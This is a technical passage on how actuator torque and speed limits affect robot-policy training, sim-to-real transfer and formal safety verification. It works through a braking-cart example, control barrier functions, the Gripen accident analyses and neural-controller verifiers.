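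The paper's table uses symbols instead of success counts. The first row lacks the corrective network, so the first two rows differ by more than the torque-speed limits. No row has the penalty without the limits. The team does give counts for the complete method, which succeeded in 91% of 157 attempts across 24 motions.

Policies can also learn to rely on the absence of a heat limit in the simulator. In *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026), policies for a two-legged robot sometimes settled into unrealistic postures that kept excessive torque on particular joints. Simulated motors that never overheat can hold such postures indefinitely. The researchers added a penalty that applies when a motor's safety margin is shrinking too fast for the amount that remains. They set the thresholds by trial and judgment, without studying in detail how the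 motors heat up.

### Robots that transferred without a torque-speed envelope

Hound's policy without clipping still ran at 4.5 m/s on the real robot, which is fast for a quadruped. The same rewards would probably have been enough for a robot that only needs to trot at 2 m/s.

Cha and colleagues studied TOCABI, a humanoid that is 1.8 m tall, weighs about 100 kg and walked at 0.4 m/s. Its policy outputs a fraction of each joint's maximum torque, so it can never command more than that maximum, but the maximum does not fall at high speed. The reward includes terms for saving energy and for imitating recorded walking.

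Cha and colleagues compared three ways of preparing such a policy for errors in the simulator, with three seeds each. When they randomized physical properties such as mass and friction, two of the three policies walked on the real robot. When they applied random forces, none did. When they disturbed the joints with torques of up to 50 Nm that depended on the robot's state, all three walked. The joints probably stayed well below the speeds at which torque falls off, so success depended on tolerating other errors. The policy's output has a built-in torque cap, so the penalties were not working alone.

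Measurements of the Unitree Go2 also suggest that the limits matter most near the top of the motors' range. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) fitted a model to the robot's behavior. In that model, the thigh and calf motors delivered 20% to 26% less torque than commanded near their maximum. The paper calls modeling this loss critical for dynamic locomotion and for jumping with a payload.

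However, some actuator errors matter even at low speed. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for ANYmal with identical rewards, including their energy penalty. The first was trained with only the robot's description file, the second with a learned actuator network, and the third with actuator properties fitted to recordings. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s on the real robot, the first policy lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s.

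Bjelonic and colleagues did not fit a torque limit, so the improvement came from other properties, such as damping. ANYmal's fitted damping is around 5 Nm per rad/s, so a joint turning at 5 rad/s loses about 25 Nm, more than a quarter of its 89 Nm maximum. A simulator without that damping overstates the torque available at the joint, even when the motor stays within its limits.

### Can the limits get in the way of learning?

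Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that enforcing a robot's real limits throughout training can make a task harder, or even impossible, to learn. They are mainly concerned with large humanoids, and their argument starts from how a policy explores.

Early in training, the policy outputs random target angles, and the simulated spring at each joint turns them into torques. A light robot stutters, the stuttering becomes quick steps, and the robot then learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs stiffer springs to hold itself up, so the same random angles produce much larger torques.

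Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that if every dimension of a robot doubles, its mass and motor torque increase 8-fold, but the spring stiffness it needs increases 16-fold. A random change in target that used 30% of the available torque on the small robot therefore uses 60% on the large one. During exploration, the large robot keeps hitting the torque limit, where different commands produce the same motion and the policy learns little from trying them. Softer springs would avoid this, but a policy trained with them transfers poorly to the real robot.

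Training for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, has two stages. The first policy trains in a simplified simulator with soft springs and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. Alongside it, another network learns to predict the robot's next pose and which feet will touch the ground. A second policy, the only one that runs on the real robot, then trains in a simulator that Apptronik has checked against that robot. This simulator uses the robot's actual spring settings, and the policy earns reward for following the predicted poses.

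Morgenstein and colleagues only postpone the limits. They report that the policy can run on the robot with no further training, but they don't give success rates or compare it with a policy trained under the limits from the start. Their argument about scale is plausible, but the Apollo case doesn't show how much the limits would have slowed learning.

Hound, which is fairly heavy at 45 kg, learned with clipping in place from the start. But its training began with slow commands, so the policy rarely reached the limit until it could already walk.

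## Why can a verifier certify an impossible plan whatever the penalties?

When Shin and colleagues trained Hound without the motors' torque-speed limits, the robot fell on a treadmill, which showed them that something was wrong. A verifier is supposed to find such faults before anyone runs the robot. But it checks a plan against a model, and if the model has no actuator limits, the verifier can certify a plan that needs more torque than the motors can produce.

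Call the model M, the specification φ and the plan π. The certificate, a proof that π satisfies φ in M, depends on those three things and nothing else. The penalized reward, r − λc(u), is not among them. The optimizer used it earlier, to pick π from all the plans that M allows. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Whether a plan passes depends only on what M predicts for it and on whether φ accepts that prediction.
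2. The penalty weight λ appears in neither M nor φ, so the set of plans that pass is the same for every λ.
3. If M has no actuator limits, this set can include plans that the machine cannot carry out.
4. Changing λ may change which plan the optimizer proposes, but it cannot remove a plan from the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. A cart model without a brake limit breaks this rule, but the proof is still mathematically correct, so checking it does not reveal the omission.

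### A wall 2 m away

The 40 kg cart is rolling at 4 m/s toward the wall, which is 2 m away, and its brakes deliver at most 100 N. The specification requires the cart to stop at or before the wall. Losing its 320 joules of kinetic energy within 2 m takes a braking force that averages at least 160 N over the stopping distance, so every plan that meets the specification uses at least 160 N at some moment.

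In a model without the brake limit, a constant braking force of 160 N stops the cart in exactly 2 m, after one second. The plan meets the specification, so the verifier certifies it.

The real brakes remove at most 200 joules over 2 m, so the cart reaches the wall with at least 120 joules left and a speed of at least √(2 × 120/40) = 2.45 m/s. A plan that coasts for the first meter and then brakes at 320 N is also certified, but the real cart would hit the wall at 3.3 m/s.

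Penalties don't help. The optimizer from the earlier cart example minimizes stopping time plus λ times the total squared deceleration, and for this wall it gives the following plans:

| Penalty weight λ | Planned braking | Certified without a brake limit? | Real speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 N for 0.4 s | yes | 3.0 m/s |
| 0.0625 | 160 N for 1 s | yes | 2.45 m/s |
| Very large | 213 N, falling steadily to zero over 1.5 s | yes | 2.45 m/s |

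With the smallest weight, the plan releases the brakes after 0.4 seconds, when the modeled cart has stopped but the real one is still moving at 3 m/s. A weight of 0.0625 gives the lowest possible peak force, which is still 60% over the limit.

This optimizer must stop the cart. If it could accept a collision in exchange for a lower reward, a heavy enough penalty on braking would make it choose the collision, and the verifier would correctly reject that plan. But no penalty weight can produce a plan that both passes and works, because no such plan exists for this wall.

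When the wall is 4 m away, some weights give plans within the brake limit and others don't. The unconstrained model certifies both kinds.

### A system that runs away

The cart doesn't speed up if its brakes are too weak. An unstable system moves away from its target unless something pushes it back, and the further it has gone, the faster it goes. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give about the simplest possible example:

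x' = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The safe region is x ≤ 2. A common way to prove that a controller can keep the system there is to define a function that measures the distance to the boundary, here h = 2 − x, and show that the controller can always stop h from falling once it reaches zero. A function that passes this kind of test is called a control barrier function.

For this system, h' = −x − u. If u has no limit, the controller can choose u = −x, which makes h' zero, so the proof succeeds for the whole region x ≤ 2. With the limit, the controller's best choice at x = 2 is u = −1, which gives h' = −1, so the system crosses the boundary.

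The strongest push, u = −1, balances the growth at x = 1, so the controller can hold the system only if it starts at or below 1. From x = 1.5, even with u = −1 throughout, the distance above 1 grows as 0.5eᵗ, and x reaches the boundary at 2 after ln 2 = 0.69 seconds. From x = 1.01, reaching the boundary takes 4.6 seconds, so a three-second test would end without a violation.

The effort penalty fails here too, and in a more stubborn way than for the cart. Suppose an optimizer minimizes the total of x² + λu² over time, ignoring the limit. The standard solution for a linear system is u = −kx, where

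k = 1 + √(1 + 1/λ).

However large λ becomes, k stays above 2. At x = 1.5 the controller therefore commands a push of more than 3, over three times the actuator's limit, because a weaker push would let x grow and incur larger penalties later. In the unconstrained model, all of these controllers bring x back to zero from anywhere in the safe region, so the verifier certifies them even though they all fail from x = 1.5 on the real system.

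*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a lecture from 1989, explains that bounded control cannot stabilize an unstable system from every starting state. If the system starts far enough from equilibrium, its growth exceeds what the largest available control input can counteract. Stein notes that the same holds when there is a limit on how fast the control can change. A proof that some controller can stabilize an unstable linear system from every starting state is therefore good evidence that the model omits the actuator limits.

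### Inputs that the controller chooses and inputs that it has to withstand

Leaving out a limit doesn't always invalidate a proof. A proof that a car never collides with the car it follows needs a model that includes the brakes of both.

If the modeled lead car can brake harder than any real car, the proof still holds, because it covers everything a real lead car might do. But if the modeled following car can brake harder than the real one, the proof may depend on braking the real car can't achieve.

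A proof about the lead car must hold for *every* input in a set W. Enlarging W makes the statement harder to prove, but a statement that is true for the larger set is also true for the smaller one. A proof about the following car needs only *at least one* suitable input in a set U. Enlarging U makes such an input easier to find, but it may not be in the smaller set, so the proof doesn't carry over.

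The same motor can appear in either role. Suppose the cart is standing still 2 m from the wall when its drive motor malfunctions, and an engineer wants to prove that the cart can't reach the wall within one second, whatever the motor does. The motor can push with at most 100 N, but the engineer's model allows 150 N. At 150 N the cart would travel ½ × (150/40) × 1² = 1.9 m, so the proof succeeds. The real cart would travel at most 1.25 m. If the model had no force limit, the proof would fail, since an unlimited force could move the cart 2 m in any length of time. The engineer would then be unable to prove a useful result, but the missing limit would not produce a false one.

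Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model "conservatively" overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible, which means allowing for more than can actually happen. This is good advice for wind, other vehicles and malfunctioning motors. But overestimating the torque available to the controller makes the proof less safe, because the verifier could then certify a plan that needs more torque than the motor can produce.

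In proofs about a trained policy, the verifier often follows the policy's own commands through the model instead of searching for a suitable input. Excess strength in the model then matters only if the policy uses it. If the policy stays within the real limits in every state that the proof covers, the machine moves as predicted and the certificate holds, even though M has no limits. If the policy commands 160 N from the cart's brakes in any of those states, the real brakes deliver only 100 N, and from then on the cart doesn't move as the proof assumes.

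### Could penalties keep impossible plans away from the verifier?

For an undemanding task, it may hardly matter that the verifier would pass an impossible plan, because a heavily penalized optimizer may never propose one. A robot that only trots slowly, for example, may never come near its limits.

But people use a verifier because they don't trust the optimizer in every situation, and this reply makes safety depend on the optimizer again. It also requires a penalty weight that works everywhere. Weights that work for a wall 4 m away fail for one 2.5 m away, and for the unstable system no weight works over the whole safe region.

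Showing that the optimizer never exceeds the actuator limit requires comparing its commands with that limit. The limit must then be stated outside the reward, where the verifier could use it directly.

### A torque bound in the specification

The force limit can be written into the specification, which then requires that the cart stop no later than the wall and that the braking force never exceed 100 N. For a fixed plan this is sound. If every force in the plan is within the limit, the brakes deliver exactly the planned force, so the real cart moves as the unconstrained model predicts, assuming the model is otherwise right. This also works for a limit that varies with speed, provided the specification compares each torque with the torque available at that moment. With the wall 2 m away, every plan now correctly fails verification.

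If the verifier searches for a controller instead of checking a given one, the search can use only forces up to 100 N, whether the bound is in the specification or in the model.

A strict bound on commands can reject a policy that is safe in practice, because the real actuator clips excessive commands. Suppose a policy commands 110 N until the cart has stopped, with the wall 4 m away. The verifier rejects it for breaking the bound, but the real brakes would deliver 100 N and stop the cart safely in 3.2 m. This error is conservative, but it could be a serious nuisance for learned policies, since Hound's policy still issued some infeasible commands after training with clipping.

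The bound has to apply at every instant. Suppose the specification instead capped the penalty term, total squared deceleration. For the wall at 4 m, braking at a constant 100 N gives a total of 10. An extremely heavy penalty produces a plan that starts at 107 N and eases off, giving a total of 7.1. A cap of 8 would accept this plan, which exceeds the brake limit, and reject the constant-braking plan, which respects it.

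Allowing a plan to exceed the limit on a small share of control steps, such as 0.5%, has a similar weakness. The machine departs from the predicted motion at the first of those steps, and an unstable machine may not return to it.

### What if the drive clips the command anyway?

Real drive electronics cap the current whatever the policy commands. This clipping protects the motor, but it doesn't make the certified motion happen. The cart hits the wall at 2.45 m/s when its brakes clip the command.

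Agrawal and Panagou show the effect in a simulated cruise control. A car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car moving at constant speed, and it can brake at no more than a quarter of gravity (2.45 m/s²). They took a barrier-based controller from earlier work, which continuously computes the braking needed to keep that distance but ignores the brake limit, and clipped its output to the limit. The clipped controller began braking at 5.0 seconds and reached the limit at 5.9 seconds, after which the car got too close. A controller they designed to account for the limit began braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the required distance throughout.

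A short calculation shows why braking late made the proof fail. The margin is h = d − 1.8v, where d is the gap in meters and v is the car's speed. Closing in on the car ahead reduces h at the closing speed, and braking raises it at 1.8 times the deceleration, which is at most 1.8 × 2.45 = 4.4 m/s. Ignoring drag, a car at the limit of the rule (h = 0) can stay within it only if it is closing at 4.4 m/s or less. With unlimited brakes, the car could stay within the rule at any closing speed by braking harder, so the unconstrained controller had no reason to brake early.

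A policy can break the distance rule without causing a collision, and clipping is sometimes harmless, as it was for the policy that commanded 110 N. To check whether clipping is harmless for a particular policy, the verifier has to compute the motion with the clipped force, so the model must include the actuator limit.

### The Gripen accidents

Aircraft engineers learned about this from limits on how fast actuators can move. The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable, so its computers must keep moving the control surfaces to hold it steady, and the hydraulics limit how fast those surfaces can turn. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and another Gripen crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. In notes added to the printed lecture, Stein attributes both accidents to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators.

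A speed limit on a control surface causes harm by adding delay. If the computer commands the surface to swing back and forth faster than it can move, the surface is still moving one way after the command has reversed. Engineers measure how much delay a control loop can tolerate by its phase margin, which is the extra lag, as a fraction of a cycle, that would start the loop oscillating. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45°, an eighth of a cycle, as typical for a fighter of this kind.

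A phase margin is usually calculated from a linear model, in which a control surface has no top speed. If the command is a smooth oscillation whose peak speed is 2.2 times the surface's limit, the real surface moves constantly at full speed, tracing a triangular wave that lags the command by 45°, which is as much as the margin allows. The margin is correct for the linear model, but it no longer describes the aircraft once commands are large and fast enough.

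Control can fail with almost no warning. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29, an unstable research aircraft. It handled small commands normally, but larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than that made the aircraft diverge.

The US National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes a flight test of an F-14 with a backup control module that cut the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. At 35 degrees per second, a surface can swing 5 degrees either way about once per second, but at 10 it can do so only about once every three seconds. The test team knew the risk and approached a tanker in stages. The handling was good to within about 5 feet of the refueling basket, since the tail had not yet needed to move faster than 10 degrees per second. On contact, the F-14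 pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Measurements from a later flight with the same problem showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the seconds before contact.

*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes the Stockholm crash. Coming out of a slow turn, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right, and the aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level. Correcting the roll drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. The delay between stick and response grew, and the pilot's further corrections fed an oscillation in roll and pitch. When he then pulled back hard, the delayed stabilizing commands were pushing the nose in the same direction. The aircraft was beyond control about 2.5 seconds after the maneuver began. The pilot ejected unhurt.

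The simulator Saab used for validation was connected to real hydraulics, so it included the speed limit. But during validation, Saab did not specifically search for commands that would set off such an oscillation.

Before the formal validation, an engineer made the aircraft lose control in simulation with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot repeated this, though less easily, and judged the margins sufficient. A review group considered such inputs a poor measure of how the aircraft behaves when a pilot is flying a precise task. The form was closed with the words "No action", and nobody wrote the problem report that the group had suggested might follow.

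That decision resembles the reply that a penalized optimizer will not propose extreme commands. Here the commands came from a pilot, and the people who assessed the finding expected pilots not to fly that way. Statens haverikommission also reproduces Saab figures suggesting that simulator sessions did not predict well what pilots would do. Three test pilots landed in similar turbulence in the air and in the simulator, and all three moved the stick less in the simulator. Saab's measure of stick activity was 14 in the air and 10 in the simulator for one pilot, 24 and 7 for another, and 11 and 2 for the third. In related simulator tests, pilots had great difficulty keeping control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of a task at their top speed.

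The investigators also visited the French procurement agency, which was overseeing another unstable fighter, the Rafale. The Rafale's developers recorded how pilots moved the controls and replayed the recordings automatically across the whole range of flight conditions, looking for every case that came near a physical limit. They then restricted the pilot's commands in software so that those cases could not occur. According to FlightGlobal, Saab later made a similar change to the Gripen's software, adding 11 filters that limit the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed.

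## How does a safety proof change when the limits are in the model?

At 1 m from the wall and rolling at 4 m/s, the 40 kg cart still counts as safe because it hasn't reached the wall, even though its brakes can't stop it in time. A proof that it never hits the wall therefore needs a set of states, each a distance and a speed, that the brakes can keep the cart inside forever. *SafeSpace* (2026), a paper on combining such sets, calls a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some control signal within the input limits keeps the system in the set. Tighter limits leave fewer control invariant sets.

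### The barrier condition for the cart

A control barrier function h describes such a set with one number per state, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In every state of the set, at least one allowed input u must satisfy

h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where h' is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. So h may fall while it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero.

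The cart's distance from the wall, d, does not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, and the brakes cannot change that instantly. A better choice is the distance that would remain after a full stop. The cart can slow by 2.5 m/s every second, so it stops in v²/5 meters, and

h = d − v²/5, which gives h' = v(u/100 − 1).

With the full 100 N, h' is zero, so the condition holds in every state where h is at least zero. At 4 m/s, those are the states at least 3.2 m from the wall. The start 2 m from the wall is outside this set, and no certificate covers it.

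Now suppose an engineer leaves out the brake limit and picks h = d − v²/10, which assumes that the cart can slow twice as fast. Then h' = v(u/200 − 1), and a force of 200 N satisfies the condition everywhere, so the function passes in a model without the limit. With u capped at 100 N, the largest possible h' is −v/2, so the condition fails when h is zero and the cart is moving. The two checks use the same inequality and differ only in the values of u they allow.

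A controller can also use a barrier function to correct an untrusted policy. At each moment, it changes the policy's command as little as possible to satisfy the condition. If α(h) = h, the cart has to brake with at least 100(1 − h/v) newtons. At 4 m/s, it needs no braking beyond 7.2 m, 50 N at 5.2 m and 100 N at 3.2 m. A cart that starts inside the set never needs more than 100 N.

### Shrinking the set until the controller can hold it

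The cart is easy because its stopping distance has a simple formula. For most machines, nobody knows the right h in advance, and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes checking a candidate as "notoriously challenging", especially when the input limits are tight. Agrawal and Panagou start from the region an engineer would like to call safe and remove states until a bounded controller can hold what is left:

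1. Write the desired region as h ≥ 0.
2. For each state, compute b₁, the smallest value of h' + α₀(h) over all allowed inputs. Keep only the states where b₁ is also at least zero.
3. Check whether some allowed input can always keep the system in the remaining set. If so, the construction is finished.
4. If not, repeat step 2 with b₁ in place of h.

Step 2 assumes the worst allowed input, although the controller would choose a better one. This is cautious, but it means that no allowed input can push the system out through the remaining part of the original boundary. The controller only has to keep the system from crossing the new boundary.

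Their unstable system, x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, makes the steps easy to follow. The desired region is x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. If α₀(h) = kh, the worst input is u = 1, and

b₁ = k(2 − x) − x − 1.

This is at least zero when x ≤ (2k − 1)/(k + 1). The designer chooses k:

| k | States kept | Can the bounded controller hold them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | x ≤ 1 | yes |
| 5 | x ≤ 1.5 | no |

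The strongest push can hold the system only up to x = 1, so k = 2 gives the largest possible set. With k = 1, the proof is valid but needlessly excludes the states between 0.5 and 1. With k = 5, the set is too large, and a second round is needed. Using α₁(b₁) = 4b₁ in that round cuts the set back to x ≤ 1.

For a more complicated system, nobody knows the best choice in advance. Agrawal and Panagou call their choices for the cruise-control example arbitrary and leave an automated search to future work.

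### What the limit changed in the cruise control

For the car that has to stay 1.8 seconds behind another, Agrawal and Panagou used two rounds of the construction. To check the result, they searched the remaining set for the state with the least slack in the final condition. The smallest value they found was 2.33, and the condition holds if the slack is at least zero. But this search problem is generally not convex, so a standard optimizer can stop at a local minimum, which makes the check weaker than a proof that covers every state.

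Their controller picks the acceleration closest to the one desired for reaching the car's 24 m/s speed limit, subject to the final barrier condition and the brake limit. The clipped controller they compared it with applied the barrier condition to the original h, so it began braking 2.1 seconds later, too late to keep the required distance.

A rough calculation shows how much extra room a bounded proof has to reserve. Suppose the car is closing in at 10 m/s. Ignoring drag, full braking takes 2.3 seconds to slow it to 4.4 m/s, the highest closing speed the brakes can handle at the edge of the rule. The margin shrinks by 6.4 m during that time, so the car has to start braking fully while it still has at least 6.4 m to spare.

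The same method worked in a simulated docking. A 1,000 kg spacecraft with a total thrust limit of 250 N approached a rotating station from 100 m to 3 m and stayed within 10 degrees of the docking axis.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no formula for the whole set. The engineer supplies a small set of states that the system can easily stay in, and a backup controller that respects the limits. A state counts as safe if the backup controller can bring the system to the small set without breaking a safety rule on the way. For the cart, the small set could be "at rest in front of the wall", with full braking as the backup. From 3.5 m at 4 m/s, the cart stops 0.3 m short of the wall, so that state is safe. The result depends on the backup, because with one that brakes at only 50 N, the cart would need 6.4 m to stop and the same state would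 not count as safe.

### Saturation inside a neural controller

Engineers use a barrier function to prove that a machine never leaves a set, and a Lyapunov function to prove that it settles at a target. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, using equations of motion that they first fit to data. They considered adding the input limit as another condition, penalizing violations during training and checking the limit with a solver afterwards. They decided against this because it would add substantially to the solver's work and the penalty would compete with stability during training. They don't measure either effect, but the second is plausible, since penalties also compete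 with the task in the rewards of legged robots.

Instead, they build the limit into the network's last step:

u = b × tanh(N(x) − N(0)).

Here x is the state measured relative to the target, N is the rest of the network and b is the input limit. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, u stays within the limit whatever the network's weights are, and the solver doesn't need to check the limit separately. Unlike clipping, tanh levels off gradually. An argument of 1 gives 76% of the limit, and an argument of 2 gives 96%.

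This version uses the same limit in both directions. If an actuator could push with 100 N one way and 60 N the other, b would be 60 N, and the controller would never use the extra 40 N in the stronger direction.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electromagnet that holds up an iron ball across a 7 mm gap. The state consists of the magnetic flux in the coil, the gap and the ball's momentum. Without control, the equilibrium is unstable. The controller could change the voltage by at most 2 volts from its steady value, and the region to verify included gaps from 5.5 to 8.5 mm. Starting from a gap of 8 mm, the ball returned to 7 mm and the voltage stayed within its limits.

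The solver, dReal, divides the region into small boxes and computes bounds on the Lyapunov conditions over each one. It verified the conditions throughout the region except in a small ball of states around the target, where the quantities are too close to zero for the bounds to be conclusive. For that ball, Hu and colleagues used a separate argument based on a linear approximation. It requires an upper bound on how sharply the equations curve, which they estimated by sampling many points. Sampling can miss the true maximum, so this part of the proof is not fully rigorous.

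Saturation also made counterexamples harder to find during training, because gradients give a search little direction where tanh is almost flat. The team therefore added a second, gradient-free search with 1,000 candidate states.

### How clipping enters a machine-checked bound

α,β-CROWN is a program that tries to prove that a quantity is positive for every state in a box. The quantity can combine a neural policy, the physics and a barrier function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. The program breaks the calculation into elementary operations. It replaces each curved or kinked operation with two straight lines, one that is never above the true value and one that is never below it. It then combines these lines into a single lower bound. If the bound is positive over the whole box, the proof is complete.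 Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again, because the lines fit more closely over a smaller range.

Clipping is among the operations it supports, under the name "hardtanh". The tutorial does not work through clipping, but it gives the lines for a simpler operation, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That is enough to derive the brake limit. For a positive command c, the brakes deliver

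min(c, 100) = c − ReLU(c − 100).

Suppose that over some box of states the policy commands between 60 and 140 N. Then c − 100 lies between −40 and 40, and the upper line for ReLU is (c − 60)/2. Subtracting this line from c gives c/2 + 30 as a lower bound on the braking force. The program can choose the slope of the lower line, and a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 100 N on the force.

| Command | Force delivered | Lower bound | Upper bound |
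|---|---|---|---|
| 60 N | 60 N | 60 N | 100 N |
| 100 N | 100 N | 80 N | 100 N |
| 140 N | 100 N | 100 N | 100 N |

With these lines, a proof that depends on strong braking can assume at most 100 N, even where the policy commands 140 N. Near the kink, the force it can assume is up to 20 N below what the brakes deliver, which may be too little for the proof to succeed. Splitting the box removes this gap in any smaller box where the commands are all below 100 N or all above it, because clipping is a straight line there and the bounds are exact. Each joint that might reach its limit adds more kinks, so a robot with many joints near their limits needs more splits.

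That calculation checks one policy. To check that some suitable input exists, Li and colleagues use the fact that h' changes linearly with each input in the systems they consider. The best input is then always at a corner of the allowed set, so the program only has to try the corners. The cart's allowed set has two corners, 0 and 100 N. Twelve motors with separate limits give 4,096 corners, although in that case one can pick the better limit for each motor separately.

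The theorem assumes the same limits in every state. With a torque-speed envelope, the torque limits change with joint speed, so an engineer would have to write each corner of the set of allowed torques as a function of speed.

### Smaller certified regions

A proof with limits usually covers fewer states than one without, partly because a limited actuator cannot keep some states safe. In *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, Thomas, He and Sentis (2018) simulated a 1 kg pendulum balanced upright on a 1.2 m arm by a motor limited to 10 Nm. At a lean of 1 radian, gravity also exerts 10 Nm, so beyond that angle the pendulum falls whatever the motor does. It also has to slow down before it gets there. By the paper's equations, at 0.9 radians it can recover only if it is moving outward at less than about 0.21 radians per second.

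The rest of the loss comes from the method. Thomas and colleagues approximated the pendulum's safe region with 50 overlapping ellipses. A simple controller can keep the pendulum inside each ellipse without exceeding the limits. The ellipses leave gaps near the edge of the safe region, and the proof doesn't cover states in those gaps, even if the motor could keep the pendulum safe from there. Similarly, the certificate for the magnetic ball covers only a rounded region inside the box the solver checked.

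Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids most of this second loss. It places a grid over the states and computes, at each point, the best safety margin that any controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. It accounts for the actuator limit by maximizing over only the allowed inputs.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts the method to check existing controllers whose position estimates can be wrong. The paper compares it with NNV 2.0, which tracks sets of states using simpler shapes, on a rover steering around an obstacle. NNV's estimate of the unsafe region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the ratio grew as the proof covered a longer time span. The larger estimate is still sound, but it labels many safe states unsafe.

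### How large a system can a verifier handle?

The grid makes the reachability method accurate, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of state variables. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, Lin and colleagues used three state variables with 101 grid points each, or about a million points. Each computation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics card. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of points by about 100, so six variables would need about a trillion.

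Other methods avoid the grid. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools of this kind on 12 test problems with neural controllers and 2 to 12 state variables. The safety claim is true in eight of the problems. Their own tool, CLIPPER, certified six of those eight, more than any other.

The largest systems any of the tools certified have six state variables. One is a car-following problem over 50 time steps, which took CLIPPER half a second, and the other is an attitude-control problem, which took 3.5 seconds. None of the tools certified a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

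The difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. None of the tools certified a four-variable spacecraft docking problem, and CLIPPER took 865 seconds on a four-variable navigation problem. But CLIPPER took only 14.6 seconds to compute a bound on the states that a 12-variable airplane could reach, although the safety claim for that airplane is false. The comparison covers one set of problems, with motion computed in discrete steps, so six variables is not a record for the whole field.

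The way a policy is trained can make it faster to verify. Li and colleagues report that a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor was five times faster to verify when training used the verifier's bounds than when it used only counterexamples.

A legged robot with twelve joints has 36 state variables, six times as many as the largest systems certified in the comparison. Its body has three position coordinates and three angles, each joint adds another angle, and each of these 18 quantities also has a speed. A grid with 100 points per variable would have 10⁷² points. A policy like Spot's, which takes in its own previous output, adds another twelve variables, and modeling delay or motor temperature adds more. The equations of motion also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground.

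An engineer could instead prove safety for a simplified model, such as a body that can slow down by at most a fixed amount each second. The proof would apply to the robot only if its legs could slow it down that quickly in every posture and at every speed the proof covers.

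## What if the limit written into the model is wrong?

Suppose the 40 kg cart's brake pads have worn, so the brakes deliver at most 80 N, but the model still allows 100 N. The verifier certifies a stop from 4 m/s whenever the wall is at least 3.2 m away. The real cart needs 4 m to stop, so from 3.2 m it hits the wall at 1.8 m/s.

The risk of a wrong limit is a serious objection to model constraints. A certificate based on a wrong limit looks as good as any other, and people may trust it more because somebody has evidently thought about the brakes. An optimizer also tends to use everything the model allows, so the fastest plan brakes with the full 100 N. A penalty weight of 0.25 or more would have kept the force at or below 80 N, given enough room to stop.

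But leaving the limit out makes the error larger. A model without a brake limit predicts that stopping is possible from any distance, so it is wrong about every wall closer than 4 m, while the model with the 100 N limit is wrong only about walls between 3.2 and 4 m away.

### Too high, too low or missing

A limit that is too high only partly fixes the original flaw, as with the worn brakes. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) calls accurate torque limits critical for running a policy on a robot without further training, and reports that correcting the knee limits alone was enough.

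A limit that is too low wastes performance. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) measured this loss on a 38 g quadrotor. By default, the drone's software lets a policy request at most 0.732 N of thrust, which leaves the motors some room to correct the drone's tilt. The team trained one policy with this cap and another with a cap of 0.916 N for the same motors. On a circle flown at 3.84 m/s, the higher cap cut the tracking error from 14.3 to 8.5 cm. It also cut the time for 20 laps of a race course from 106.2 to 99.8 seconds. But at 4.08 m/s, the policy with the higher cap tracked the circle less accurately than the default one. The real motors reached their limits more often than the simulated ones, so the room left by the default cap may have helped at that speed.

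The model can also omit a kind of limit entirely, as Spot's simulator omitted the power budget that its twelve motors share. Miller and colleagues compared their baseline policy with one trained using their fitted limits while the real robot accelerated to 4 m/s. Under both policies, the knees had difficulty producing the torque needed to swing the legs forward. Each leg fell behind its target angle, and the controller responded by commanding even more torque. The policy trained with the fitted limits gave steadier commands than the baseline, but it still swung the legs more slowly than in simulation.

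No single value for the knee's torque limit can reproduce the effect of a power budget shared between joints. A limit low enough for the moment in a stride when the joints draw the most power would be too low for the rest of the stride. A verifier using this model could still certify a stride in which every joint stays within its own limit curve but their total power exceeds the budget.

### Limits that move during use

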